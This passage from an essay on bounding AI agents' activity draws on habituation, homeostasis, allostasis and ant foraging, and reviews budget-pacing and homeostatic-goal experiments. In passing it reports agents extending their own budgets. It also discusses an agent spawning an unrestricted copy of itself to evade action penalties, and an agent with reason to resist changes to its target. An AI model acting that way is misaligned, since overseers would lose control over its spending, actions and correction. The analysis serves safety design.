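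Animals don't need an exact match, because habituation to one stimulus generalises to others. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* lists this among Thompson and Spencer's original nine characteristics. The runtime can generalise a little by converting arguments to a standard form before it computes the hash, which would catch the two file names. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) goes further and looks for stretches of approximately similar behaviour. It rightly cautions the agent that the actions "are not necessarily identical" and suggests a materially different next step.

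The caution makes sense because a small change in a call's text can greatly change what the call does. An agent reading a long file may request lines 1 to 200, then 201 to 400, and so on. An agent paying suppliers may make 30 payments that differ only in an invoice number. The calls in each set look repetitive, and their embeddings would probably be close together, but every call does something new.

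The results of a tool call are often a better guide than its arguments. The file reader gets different text each time, while the agent with the wrong file name gets the same error. A circuit breaker that counts failures per tool would therefore stop the agent with the wrong file name but not the file reader. If it counts only repeats of the same error, it has to ignore timestamps and request numbers, which can make the same error look new.

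### A repeated alarm that is real

Suppose an agent monitoring a company's servers receives a warning every ten minutes that a disk is about to fail. Each time, it sends the same message to the engineer on call, who is asleep. A rule that allows only three identical messages would block further messages after half an hour, even though the disk is no better.

Animals habituate less to strong or important stimuli. The students in the tone experiment responded more when they had to count the tones than when they had no task. But their responses still declined while they were counting, so importance alone did not prevent habituation. A runtime can do better by completely exempting particular alarms from habituation, but the developer, not the agent, has to choose them in advance.

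The language model can also cause a missed alarm. If the agent has dismissed five false warnings from a sensor, its context contains five examples of dismissing that warning. A model that imitates its earlier responses may then dismiss the sixth, which is real. The agent has repeated its own response too readily, though from outside this looks like habituation. Handling each warning in a fresh context would remove the examples, but it would also remove the useful information that this sensor has been wrong before.

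Completely suppressing repeats also loses information, as too much suppression did in the model of Nicoletti and colleagues. The runtime could replace the series with one notice giving the number of unacknowledged warnings, instead of sending or blocking the fourth message. If there is still no answer, it could phone the engineer and then a second person. This escalation is modelled on sensitization, in which a response grows with repetition. It needs its own limit, such as a fixed list of people to call, and it should end when somebody acknowledges the alarm rather than after a set number of messages.

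## Set points and allostasis: limits that adjust to conditions

Refractory periods and habituation limit activity, but a set point bounds a state, such as body temperature, and can increase activity. For example, a cold animal shivers harder as it gets colder.

*Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014) distinguishes the variable the body regulates from the responses it controls to regulate it. For example, the body regulates blood oxygen by controlling breathing. During exercise, breathing can become much faster while blood oxygen stays stable. A cap on breaths per minute would steady breathing but let blood oxygen fall. Eating works in a similar way over longer periods. The psychologist George Collier found that rats changed the timing, size and number of their meals to suit the conditions he set, yet kept a stable body weight.

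Ant colonies do something similar collectively. *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency* (Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the frequency of foragers' trips falls linearly as the colony fills with food.

Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its backlog of customer complaints below 20. On most days this takes a few dozen replies. After a faulty update produces 2,000 complaints, the same instruction would have the agent reply as fast as it can, perhaps before it knows what went wrong. So the company needs a separate rate limit, and must accept that the backlog will exceed 20 while the limit applies. A dehydrated animal in the heat may make the same kind of compromise, letting its temperature rise instead of losing water by sweating or panting.

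### Corrections that arrive late

A set point can also make a system unstable if corrections are large and arrive late. Suppose an agent tries to keep a company's current account at $10,000. Every morning it reads a two-day-old statement, then transfers in or out the whole difference between that balance and the target.

On Monday a $1,000 bill reduces the balance to $9,000. On Tuesday the agent sees Sunday's balance of $10,000 and does nothing. On Wednesday it sees Monday's $9,000 and adds $1,000, which restores the balance to $10,000. But on Thursday it sees Tuesday's balance, which was still $9,000, and adds another $1,000. The account stays at $11,000 until Saturday, when the agent first sees the surplus. It withdraws $1,000 that day and again on Sunday, which brings the balance back to $9,000. The cycle then repeats every six days, although no further bill arrives and every transfer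 is correct for the balance the agent can see.

If x_t is the gap between the balance and the target on day t, and k is the share of the visible gap that the agent corrects, then

x_{t+1} = x_t − k · x_{t−1}

In the example, k is 1. Substituting x_t = zᵗ gives z² − z + k = 0, whose roots determine how the account behaves. If k is a quarter or less, the balance returns to the target without overshooting. If k is between a quarter and 1, the balance overshoots, but the swings die out. With k at one half, for instance, the balance peaks $250 too high and then settles. If k is above 1, each swing is larger than the last.

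Longer delays require smaller corrections. With week-old statements, the swings would die out only if the agent corrected less than about 24% of the gap each day.

A rate limit shrinks the swings without ending them. If the runtime caps each transfer at $200 and the agent still tries to correct the whole gap, the account ends up moving between $9,800 and $10,200 every six days. The agent would do better to record the transfers that have not yet reached the statement and subtract them from the gap. Cloud budgets that depend on day-old billing data have the same weakness.

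### How the internet adjusts its sending rates

In October 1986, the data rate between two sites about 400 yards apart in Berkeley, California, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Overloaded equipment was discarding packets of data, and the senders retransmitted them, which added to the overload. Two years later, the computer scientist Van Jacobson published remedies, and the internet still uses descendants of them.

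In the classic version, a sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halves the amount of data it keeps in transit. While no packets are lost, it adds one packet per round trip (the time for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return), so its sending rate rises more slowly than it falls.

This rule also shares capacity fairly. Suppose two senders use a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and one sends 80 while the other sends 20. Both lose a packet and halve their rates, to 40 and 10. After 25 round trips they fill the link again, with 65 and 35. After the next loss and recovery, they send 57.5 and 42.5. Each cut halves the difference between their rates and each increase leaves it unchanged, so they approach equal shares even though neither receives information about the other's rate.

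A runtime could treat agents that share a tool in the same way, halving an agent's limit whenever the tool reported an overload and otherwise adding one call a minute. This would protect the tool, but not the people affected by a mistaken agent whose calls succeed. The DN42 agent's repeated steps kept working, so this rule would have steadily raised the agent's limit.

### How harvester ants adjust their foraging

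Harvester ants in the New Mexico desert adjust how quickly they leave the nest in response to success instead of overload. A forager dries out while it searches for seeds, and the colony gets its water from the fats in those seeds, so it has to lose water to get water. Foragers almost always search until they find a seed, so they come back sooner when food is plentiful. In a narrow entrance tunnel, ants returning with seeds touch ants that are waiting to leave. The more often this happens, the sooner the waiting ants go out.

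Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, tested this response in 62 trials with 13 colonies. They filmed each colony's trails for 20 minutes and, for about three of those minutes, stopped returning foragers from reaching the nest. Fewer ants then left the nest. When foragers could return again, the rate of ants going out recovered after a lag.

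The researchers described the process with a simple rule, which they applied to successive short slots of time:

α_n = max(α_{n−1} − qD_{n−1} + cA_n − d, α_min)

Here α_n is the expected number of ants leaving in slot n, and the actual number, D_n, varies randomly around it. A_n is the number of ants returning with food, and each return raises the rate by c. Each departure lowers the rate by q, because it removes a waiting ant from the tunnel and the next one takes time to move up. The term d makes the effect of old contacts fade. The minimum, α_min, accounts for the few ants that leave even when none return.

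Prabhakar and colleagues set q to 0.05 and d to zero in their simulations, and chose the value of c that best fitted each trial. If c is also 0.05, on average one ant leaves for each one that returns. When the returns stop, the expected outflow drops by about 5% per slot and halves in about 14 slots, without any ant having to know that food has become scarce.

The fit was uneven, with a relative error that averaged 0.6 across the trials and reached 4.9 in the worst. The simulated departures also followed the returns more closely than the real ones did, probably because the model leaves out influences such as nest shape. More encouragingly, using a value of c from a colony's other trials changed the error by only about 16%, little more than the change from random variation between simulations at low foraging rates.

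The simulations took the returns from the field data, but in a real colony the returning ants are the ones that left earlier. If each return sends out more than one ant on average, foraging can keep growing, like a population of agents with a fan-out number above one, until the colony runs short of ants or food. *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* studies this closed loop.

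For an agent, the equivalent would be a token bucket that refills with results instead of time. Suppose an agent that emails customers about unpaid invoices starts with permits for 20 emails and gets two more whenever a customer pays. If the invoices are correct and customers pay, the agent can send emails faster, but if the amounts are wrong and nobody pays, it stops after 20. A small daily minimum of permits would let it try again later, as α_min does for the ants.

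Customers may take weeks to pay, and a late signal can make the rate swing as the bank balance did. *Delay-Induced Hopf Bifurcation and Entropy-Based Distributional Uncertainty* examines oscillations caused by delay in a model of ant foraging. The signal must also be hard to fake. In *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*, Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013) got colonies to send out more foragers by adding artificial ants that carried the odours of both food and foragers. Neither odour worked alone. An agent that could mark invoices as paid could grant itself permits, so the runtime should take the figure from the bank.

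### Allostasis and its critics

Both rules react to something that has already happened. Animals also adjust in advance, and in 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the word "allostasis" for regulation that relies on this, defining it as achieving stability through change. According to Ramsay and Woods, the original theory held that the most efficient regulation uses experience to anticipate needs, that the level the body defends should change with circumstances, and that the brain coordinates the responses. For example, a person may maintain a higher blood pressure in a stressful job than in a calmer one.

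Body temperature can change because the set point has moved or because the body has failed to hold it, and a thermometer reading may not show which. The physiologist Christopher Gordon calls the first kind of change regulated and the second forced. In a sauna, the rise in temperature is forced, and the body sweats to bring it down. At the start of a fever, the rise is regulated, and the body shivers to push its temperature up further. An agent's bill can likewise double for different reasons. If the runtime's log shows many refused requests, the agent is trying to exceed its limit, but if it shows none, somebody may have raised the limit.

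Day (2005), in *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry*, argues that the concept of allostasis rests on a misreading of homeostasis and adds little to an accurate reading of it. The historical part of this objection is strong, because neither Bernard nor Cannon required a fixed value, and Hammel was modelling an adjustable set point by 1965. Day also objects to treating stress as part of allostasis, because this blurs the difference between ordinary regulation and the brain's response to stress.

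Sterling wanted allostasis to replace homeostasis altogether. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* reports that his critics have mostly attacked his claim about fixed set points, while few dispute that the brain anticipates. Cannon did not discuss learned anticipation, but Ramsay and Woods think homeostasis can easily accommodate it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to broaden the old term or replace it with a new one. Ramsay and Woods list a dozen terms for variations on regulation, and *Beyond canonical homeostasis* calls such concepts the "conceptual children" of homeostasis.

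The phrase "allostatic set point" is also problematic because the brain may store no target temperature for allostasis to change. Romanovsky argues that body temperature is instead only a balance among separate loops. Ramsay and Woods accept this view and apply it to both concepts.

Ramsay and Woods still see a use for allostasis, and they give armadillos as one example. In air at −5 °C, armadillos shivered so much that their body temperature rose by up to 3 °C above its level in comfortable surroundings. In a later experiment, the rise lasted throughout a three-hour exposure. Ordinary negative feedback should have stopped the shivering once the animals had regained the lost heat. One possible explanation is that cold sensors near the skin kept triggering heat production while warm sensors deeper in the body triggered cooling. Body temperature would then settle where the two responses balanced,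 and maintaining both would use a lot of energy. Ramsay and Woods argue that such wasteful competition between control loops fits allostasis better than homeostasis, and that researchers should study how the loops interact, not only the variable they affect.

AI agents can also work against each other, as the armadillo's loops may do. One agent might delete old files to keep a disk below 80% full while another restores any file missing from the latest backup. Disk use would stay around 80% while the agents deleted and restored the same files all night. An alarm on disk space would never go off, so the company would also have to count the agents' actions to detect the conflict.

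### The cost of a limit that keeps rising

In 1993 Bruce McEwen and Eliot Stellar introduced the term "allostatic load" for the strain of holding a variable away from its earlier level for a long time. Adrenaline and cortisol help an animal through an emergency, but they wear down the body and brain if their levels stay high. This focus on strain changed the tone of the theory, since Sterling and Eyer had presented allostasis as efficient regulation. Day questions whether the strain needs a new concept, because homeostatic regulation also strains the body.

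With agents, part of the load may fall on people. Suppose an agent may make ten payments a day on its own and needs approval for any more. If it asks for 300 approvals every day, the reviewer may start to approve them without reading. The limit would still appear to work, even though nobody was checking the extra payments. Counting how often the agent reaches its limit would reveal the problem earlier than counting improper payments.

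George Koob and Michel Le Moal used allostasis to explain addiction. In their account, the brain responds to a drug's pleasure with opposing processes that last longer than the pleasure does. If the next dose comes before these processes have faded, they build up, and the person's ordinary mood settles at a lower level. Further doses then do more to lift the person back towards normal than to give pleasure, and each one lowers the ordinary mood further. Ramsay and Woods quote Koob's definition of an allostatic state as "a state of chronic deviation of the regulatory system" from its normal level.

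In a 1998 experiment by Serge Ahmed and Koob, rats that could take cocaine for one hour a day took a steady amount, while rats with six hours of access took more and more. The escalation could be explained by a shifted set point or by the drug becoming more attractive to the rats, and the amounts alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Budgets can escalate too, because some AI services let customers buy more credit automatically when their balance runs low. If a service added $50 whenever the balance fell below $10, the ledger agent, which spent almost $14 a second, would have triggered a purchase about every four seconds. This arrangement is a set point for the balance. The service keeps it between about $10 and $60 by charging the customer's card more often as the agent spends faster.

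A helpful manager can cause the same problem more slowly. Suppose the manager raises an agent's monthly limit of $100 by 20% every time the agent reaches it. If the agent always finds more to do, the limit reaches $892 after 12 raises, though each raise looks modest compared with the one before. The rule is worse if the agent decides when to raise the limit, since the agents in Ramp Labs' experiment usually extended their own budgets.

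The comparison with addiction is imperfect. The brain counteracts the drug, so the same dose does less, but a dollar buys an agent as much computing in December as it did in January. Only the amount the manager regards as normal changes. That makes the creep easier to stop, because the manager can restore the old limit without causing withdrawal.

Raising a limit ahead of expected work is better than raising it because the agent has used up its allowance. A shop that expects more orders in December can raise its agent's limit on the first of the month and have the runtime lower it automatically in January. For unexpected work, a person could approve an increase that ends with the task. A separate ceiling that no automatic rule can move would limit the damage if the shop's forecast were wrong.

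### Agents that can see their remaining budget

An agent could also anticipate later needs itself by using less of its budget early on. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this by giving them six problems at once with one shared budget. It included 50 of these contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. In one version, the models used tools and the budget was a number of actions. The runtime showed each model how many actions it had used and had left, and blocked further problem-solving actions when none remained. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model had used without a limit.

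Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately at a range of budgets, five times at each. From these runs they calculated the best way to divide each contest's budget. Across six models, this division did better than the models' own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

With tools and the looser budget, Tencent's Hy-3 solved an average of 0.80 abstract reasoning problems per contest, although its separate runs suggested it could have solved 4.32. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 5.12 out of a possible 5.34 under the same conditions. Hy-3 had solved 1.22 with the tighter budget, so four times as many actions did not help it. On the tighter budget, four of the six models missed solvable problems mainly because they had spent their actions on other problems. On the looser budget, four models missed them mainly because they stopped after partial progress.

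The calculated division is an unfair standard because it uses information about each problem that an agent could not have at the start. It also selects the most successful results from only five runs per budget, which favours lucky runs. An equal split needs no such information, and in a version without tools, giving each problem a sixth of the looser budget beat the models' own choices for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both counts). This comparison still favoured the equal split, because a problem counted as solved if any of the separate attempts had succeeded within that share.

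A scheduling rule that Wang and colleagues tried in live contests gives better evidence. On the tighter budget, the rule made the agent take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. In programming, this raised the scores of all three models tested, with DeepSeek V4 Pro going from 2.60 problems to 4.10. But in abstract reasoning, Hy-3's score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that a first attempt at a program produces informative test results, while a quick look at an abstract puzzle reveals little about whether more work will help.

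*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate controller for pacing, which decides before each action whether the agent's model may reason briefly or at length. In some tests, the agent had a total of 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 turns, with a limit of 128 tokens on a short turn and 1,024 on a long one. If the agent took all 20 turns and used each turn's full allowance, at most six turns could be long.

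To train the controller, Yan and colleagues restored the agent to the same point in a task twice. They allowed long reasoning in one copy and short reasoning in the other, then ran both to the end. The difference between the outcomes showed what the extra reasoning was worth at that point. From such pairs, the controller learned to calculate

U = Q + λG − p_O·O − p_H·H

Q is the predicted gain in the quality of the final result, and G is the predicted saving in later work, weighted by λ. O grows when a long turn would take a large share of the remaining budget, and H grows when it would leave too little for later short turns. The penalty weights p_O and p_H are also learned. The controller proposes a long turn if U is zero or more. On the last turn, O and H are both zero because no later turns need the budget.

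On one memory test, the agent answered 81.3% of 155 questions correctly, compared with 71.0% when every turn was short and 74.8% when turns were long wherever the budget allowed. On programming problems, it solved 93 of 126, against 92 with long turns, and used about half as many tokens. But on another memory test, it scored 81.3%, against 83.9% with long turns. Halving both prices cut the score on the first memory test to 72.9%, and doubling them cut it to 76.1%.

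PORA rations an agent's reasoning rather than its actions. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent that reasons too briefly makes a wrong calendar entry and then needs two more steps to fix it. Reasoning less can therefore lead an agent to take more external actions.

Time is another budget that an agent can watch. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to check a timer and finish before a deadline. The model first learned from examples of answers completed on time. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which late answers earned nothing. In the test, each deadline was three quarters of the time that the problem had taken without one. The share of answers that arrived on time was:

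| Problems | Before training | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 36.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| MATH (easier mathematics) | 48.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples, and the fully trained model still missed nearly half of its deadlines. Reinforcement learning without time limits left the model less punctual than it was after the examples alone. Training can therefore improve punctuality somewhat, but a company that needs an agent to stop at noon should have the runtime stop it.

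The reward Ma and colleagues used in training would also be a bad choice for an action budget. A correct answer earned a bonus that grew as the model used more of its time, which encouraged it to think longer when it could. With a budget of 100 emails, a similar bonus would encourage an agent to send all 100. A time budget doesn't determine how many actions an agent takes. In text games with fast tools, smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones because they fitted more moves into the same time.

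An agent that learns its own pace can learn to speed up when it should slow down. In *Learning When to Act*, Di Gioia (2026) considers an agent that chooses how long to wait between steps. One number in its formula sets how much longer it waits when overloaded. Suppose training raises this number after good outcomes and lowers it after bad ones. Overload leads to bad outcomes, so training lowers the number, the agent waits less, and the overload gets worse. To counter this, Di Gioia adds a reward for waiting longer during an overload. The complete system, which also has other new parts, was 22.8% more efficient than one with a fixed wait.

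### A homeostatic controller for tone

*Gubernaut*, published in July 2026, describes a controller that aims to keep an agent calm in conversation. A small model rates each incoming message for intensity, I, from 0 to 1, and for how friendly or hostile it is, v, from 1 to −1. The controller then updates a number called arousal:

arousal ← arousal + g · I · max(0, −v) − d

The constants g and d are fixed, and the controller keeps the result within set bounds. Hostile messages raise arousal, which falls when they stop. When arousal is high, or a single message is hostile enough, the controller instructs the agent's model to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility. It also lowers the randomness of the model's output, if the provider allows this.

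The first version's arithmetic was correct, but it left out v and responded to intensity alone. It therefore treated a heartfelt apology as another attack, and arousal rose.

In the main test, four models wrote replies with and without the controller, and the same four models judged all the replies on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive). Replies written with the controller were calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of writer and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The average improvement ranged from 1.48 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were calm even without the controller.

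*Gubernaut* relies most on the finding that, with all four models, arousal rose during scripted attacks and fell after the attacker apologised. But the formula guarantees this pattern as long as the ratings are sensible. Testing whether the feedback adds anything would require comparing the controller with a fixed instruction to stay calm. *Gubernaut* plans that comparison but does not include it.

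The controller places no limit on how many tools an agent calls, how much it spends or how many helpers it starts. It measures repetition in the incoming messages but not in the agent's own actions. The invoice agent could send all its wrong emails while its tone stayed even. A developer could feed failed tool calls into the same formula in place of hostile messages, and have high arousal lengthen the agent's cooldown. The waits would then grow during a run of failures and shrink afterwards, much like the increasing delays engineers already use between retries.

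## Goals that can be satisfied

A rate limit can stop an agent without removing its incentive to continue. If an agent earns a point for each invoice it sends, another invoice is still worth a point after the agent reaches the limit, so the agent gains from finding a way around it. Some researchers therefore want to put the limit in the goal, so that doing more than a certain amount adds nothing to the agent's score or lowers it.

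### Rewards that level off or turn negative

Suppose an office wants 100 paperclips in a bin. A linear reward gives the agent one point per clip, so 10,000 clips earn 100 times as much as the 100 the office wanted. One alternative is a penalty equal to the squared distance from the target. With x clips in the bin, the score is

−(x − 100)²

| Clips in the bin | Linear score | Value of one more clip (linear) | Squared-distance score | Value of one more clip (squared) |
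|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | +1 | −2,500 | +99 |
| 99 | 99 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 100 | 100 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 150 | 150 | +1 | −2,500 | −101 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | +1 | −98,010,000 | −19,801 |

With the squared penalty, each added clip is worth less than the one before as the bin fills to 100, much as the extra heat in Hammel's equation falls as the body warms. Past 100, each clip increases the penalty by more than the one before.

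Economists often use a milder kind of reward, called concave, which keeps rising but by less with each unit. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the number of clips, going from 100 to 200 adds only as much as going from 10 to 20. But the reward never falls, so an agent with nothing else to do would keep making clips unless each one also carried a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 points per clip, the agent stops at about 100 clips, and with half that penalty it stops at about 200. How well a concave goal limits excess therefore depends on how well someone has set the penalty.

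The shape of the reward matters more when an agent has several goals. Suppose a company wants 50 complaints answered and 50 refunds processed each day. If the agent earns one point for each task, it scores 100 whether it does what the company wanted or answers 100 complaints and ignores the refunds. If complaints are slightly quicker to handle, the agent has no reason to process any refunds. If the reward instead penalizes the squared distance from each target, answering 100 complaints and no refunds scores −5,000, while meeting both targets scores zero.

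### Paperclips as doses

Both kinds of reward need somebody to decide how much is enough. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry and four colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate that amount. The value-loading problem is how to give an AI system human values. The proposal starts from hormesis, a pattern in which small doses help and large ones harm. One example is coffee. An analysis of 12 observational studies linked drinking up to 600 millilitres a day to a lower risk of depression, and drinking more to a higher risk.

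One proposal treats each action an agent takes as a dose and models its effect on people with Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory from psychology. In this theory, a pleasant event causes a brief good feeling (the a-process), then a weaker but longer bad one (the b-process). As in Koob and Le Moal's account of addiction, the bad feelings add up if the event recurs too soon.

The model represents the two processes as stores that fill and drain. Each paperclip fills the store behind the pleasant effect, which halves in about 35 minutes as it drains into the store behind the unpleasant effect. That one takes nearly three hours to halve, so frequent paperclips make it build up. If the agent makes f clips a minute for long enough, the two stores settle at average levels of 50f and 250f. With the default settings, the net feeling is then

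H = (50f)² / (1 + (50f)²) − 3(250f)² / (E² + (250f)²)

The pleasant term cannot exceed 1, while the unpleasant one can approach 3. E is the level of the unpleasant store that produces half its maximum effect, so a larger E means people tolerate more clips. The curves matter because, if both effects doubled whenever the rate doubled, a behaviour that was good at one rate would be good at every rate.

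In the paper's example, an office of ten people needs about 0.015 paperclips a minute, or roughly one an hour. With E at 12.4, the formula gives:

| One paperclip every | Pleasant effect | Unpleasant effect | Net feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 67 minutes | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
| 40 minutes | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 0.86 | 1.51 | −0.65 |

The best rate is one clip every 67 minutes, and the safe limit is one every 40 minutes, where the net feeling falls to zero. These match the rates of 0.015 and 0.025 clips a minute that Henry and colleagues report. However, their equation does not produce those rates with the value they give for E, 9.2. They give 12.4 for a different example, so they may have swapped the two values.

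The discrepancy happens to show how sensitive the limit is. Setting H to zero and solving for f gives

f = √((E² − 75) / 125,000)

Lowering E from 12.4 to 9.2 reduces the limit from one clip every 40 minutes to one every 114 minutes. With E at 8.6, no rate is worthwhile. A modest error in measuring how quickly people tire of paperclips could therefore change the limit from about one clip every two hours to none.

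In the other example, work surges and the office needs five paperclips at once. The researchers simulate the total feeling that follows batches of different sizes. The total peaks at five clips and returns to about zero at 12. They regard the gap between the peak and this limit as a safety margin, but a batch of 12 does the office no good overall, because the clips after the fifth cancel the benefit of the first five.

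### Where the numbers come from

Henry and colleagues assumed that an office needs one paperclip an hour, then adjusted E until the curve peaked at that rate. A manager who already knows the right rate could set it directly as a rate limit. The model adds a graded account of what happens above and below that rate. It also provides a limit, but that limit also depends on constants that the researchers chose because they gave a sensible result.

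The method would produce new information only if somebody measured the two effects. The researchers suggest brain scans and repeated questionnaires during people's ordinary day, and acknowledge that little research has measured how quickly such feelings fade. They also assume that pleasure can stand in for usefulness. That is doubtful for much of what agents do, such as the ledger agent's 15,000 calls, during which nobody in the accounts department would have felt anything.

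Because the pleasant effect comes first, a study that stops early will record most of the benefit but miss much of the harm, and so set the limit too high. With some settings of the model, the total never becomes negative, however often the agent acts, so the agent has no limit, which is the danger the method is supposed to remove.

Under the proposal, the agent keeps a database so that not every action has to be measured. People set the values for some simple actions, and the agent estimates the values for a new action from similar ones, asking a person when nothing is close enough. The researchers recognise that similar actions can have different effects. Emailing an invoice to the customer who owes the money is nearly identical to emailing it to another customer with the same surname, but the second action is harmful even if it happens only once.

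The experiments simulated feelings and did not include an agent making paperclips. The researchers suggest wrapping their code around the outputs of almost any AI model. This would add another rate limit to the runtime, with a more elaborate way of setting it. The agent's goal would change only if developers also used the curve as a reward in training.

### The case for several targets

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, makes a broader argument in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Organisms do not maximise food or warmth. They keep many variables within tolerable ranges, and an excess of any one is bad for that very need, as well as for the others. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. Pihlakas proposes giving agents goals of the same kind, for instance by adding up squared penalties:

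score = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the current value of the i-th variable, sᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its importance. The variables can include measures of safety, such as the number of people harmed, which has a target of zero.

He expects such an agent to attend to whichever variable is furthest from its target instead of pushing one to an extreme, and to rest once everything is close enough. It would have less to gain from drastic measures, because no score can exceed zero. He also expects it to be easier to correct, since it would expect people to change its targets.

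Although gains are limited, the penalty can grow without limit. If a faulty update leaves 2,000 complaints where the target is 20, the squared penalty is almost four million points, and the first reply alone reduces it by nearly 4,000. The agent then has the strongest reason to act fast when the company most needs its separate rate limit.

The formula does not make an agent easy to correct either. If a manager wants to lower the paperclip target from 100 to 50, the new outcome would score 2,500 points lower under the old target. An agent that judges the future by its present target therefore has a reason to prevent the change. Pihlakas avoids this by assuming that the agent accepts in advance that targets may change, and he lists handling such changes among the problems that still need work.

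He also raises a difficulty for bounding action rates. Some needs are bounded on any given day but return the next, like a person's need for novelty. If office workers take 30 clips from the bin every day, an agent with a target of 100 will make 30 more every day for as long as it runs, because its goal limits the number of clips in the bin, not the total it makes. Switching between goals also takes time. An animal that ran to the water after every bite of food would keep its hunger and thirst balanced but spend most of its time running.

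### An agent that never finishes checking

When the bin holds exactly 100 clips, the squared penalty is zero, but the agent can stop only if it knows that there are 100. Suppose it has counted once, with a 1% chance of being off by one, so the expected penalty is 0.01 points. A recount that reduces the chance to 0.1% gains 0.009 points, another that reduces it to 0.01% gains 0.0009, and so on. These gains never reach zero, so if counting carries no penalty, the agent should count forever. It might also build a wall around the bin in case somebody takes a clip.

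A tolerance band, such as anything from 95 to 105, reduces the gains from recounting but doesn't eliminate them, because there is always some chance that the true number is outside the band. A penalty for each action does end the checking. If each recount deducts 0.001 points, only the first is worth making.

A reader objected to this remedy on the forum where Pihlakas published the essay. An agent might want exactly 100 paperclips in the bin and find every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It would be too lazy to build a fortress, but it could rent a server and run a copy of its own code with the laziness removed. The copy would work tirelessly to make the 100 clips a little more certain, and the original would have taken only one small action. Giving the agent other goals does not obviously help, since it can attend to those while the copy builds the fortress.

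Pihlakas agreed that this could happen but said that bounded goals are necessary, not sufficient, for safety. He disputed that the copy would have no downside for the original, because the original would be accountable for whatever the copy did. A well-designed helper should also respect the original agent's other targets and get diminishing returns from thickening the walls. He added that someone who orders 100 paperclips presumably wants to take them away and use them, so the order rarely means keeping 100 in the bin forever.

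The last point is good advice for specifying tasks. The others assume that the agent already cares about being accountable and builds its helpers carefully, which is much of what is in dispute. A penalty for actions works only if the agent is also penalized for its helpers' actions. As with budgets, the runtime can close this loophole by counting helpers' actions toward the original agent's total or by forbidding helpers.

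### Testing models with one target and two

All these arguments assume an agent that chooses whatever scores best, but a language model may not do that, even if the scoring rule is in its prompt. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested what two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did when their prompts described a target. Each played several simple games, with ten trials of 100 steps per game. At each step, the model saw the current state, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with a whole number of potatoes to eat or harvest.

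In the simplest homeostasis game, eating potatoes raises an internal level that has a target. The level then changes randomly, falling by about one unit per step on average. The model cannot eat a negative amount, so it can lower the level only by waiting. It earns one point per potato and receives no penalty while the level stays within ten units of the target. Outside that range, it loses ten points per unit of distance from the target at every step. If a potato pushes the level from ten units above the target to 11, the model therefore earns one point and loses 110.

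Both models largely succeeded at this. Two targets were much harder, although the levels were independent, so a model could have treated them as two copies of a game it already played well. The models often did this for tens of steps, then let one level run far past its target or stopped correcting it.

In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, a model at first kept levels A and B within about five units of their targets. At step 8, it added five units to B, which was already three units too high. It added ten at step 10, and by step 26 B was 284 units too high. From step 31, the additions grew by five each step, from 15 to 35. At step 99, the model added 325 units, which earned 325 points against a penalty of more than 100,000 and left B 10,984 units above its target.

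Level A stayed close to its target in the published steps of that run. At step 100, A was six units too low and the model added six to A and nothing to B, so it could still read a level and correct it.

Another game used concave rewards instead of targets. At each step, a model could harvest up to ten units and divide them as it liked between two goals, which started at 110 and 120. Each goal's reward was logarithmic, and the model was penalized for letting the totals drift apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the same goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the game's formula, that harvest earned about 254 points over the whole run, compared with about 337 for an even split. The imbalance penalty in the final step alone was 460 points.

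Telling the models that balance was beneficial noticeably improved their results but did not prevent every failure. In one trial with this hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split, but by step 6 it was putting everything into one goal, and it did so until the end.

The models also had trouble with a renewable stock of potatoes that grew back faster when more remained. The stock could hold at most 20 potatoes. Starting from a full stock, a model could harvest five per step indefinitely, but if it harvested everything, only one would grow back per step. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that one model let the stock fill up and then took too little, while the other took too much but never exhausted it.

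### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble a runaway optimiser, a system that pursues one quantity without limit at the expense of everything else. The accelerating run looks like this for B but not for A. An agent trying to collect as many points as possible for eating would have overfed both, since nothing in that game made it choose between them.

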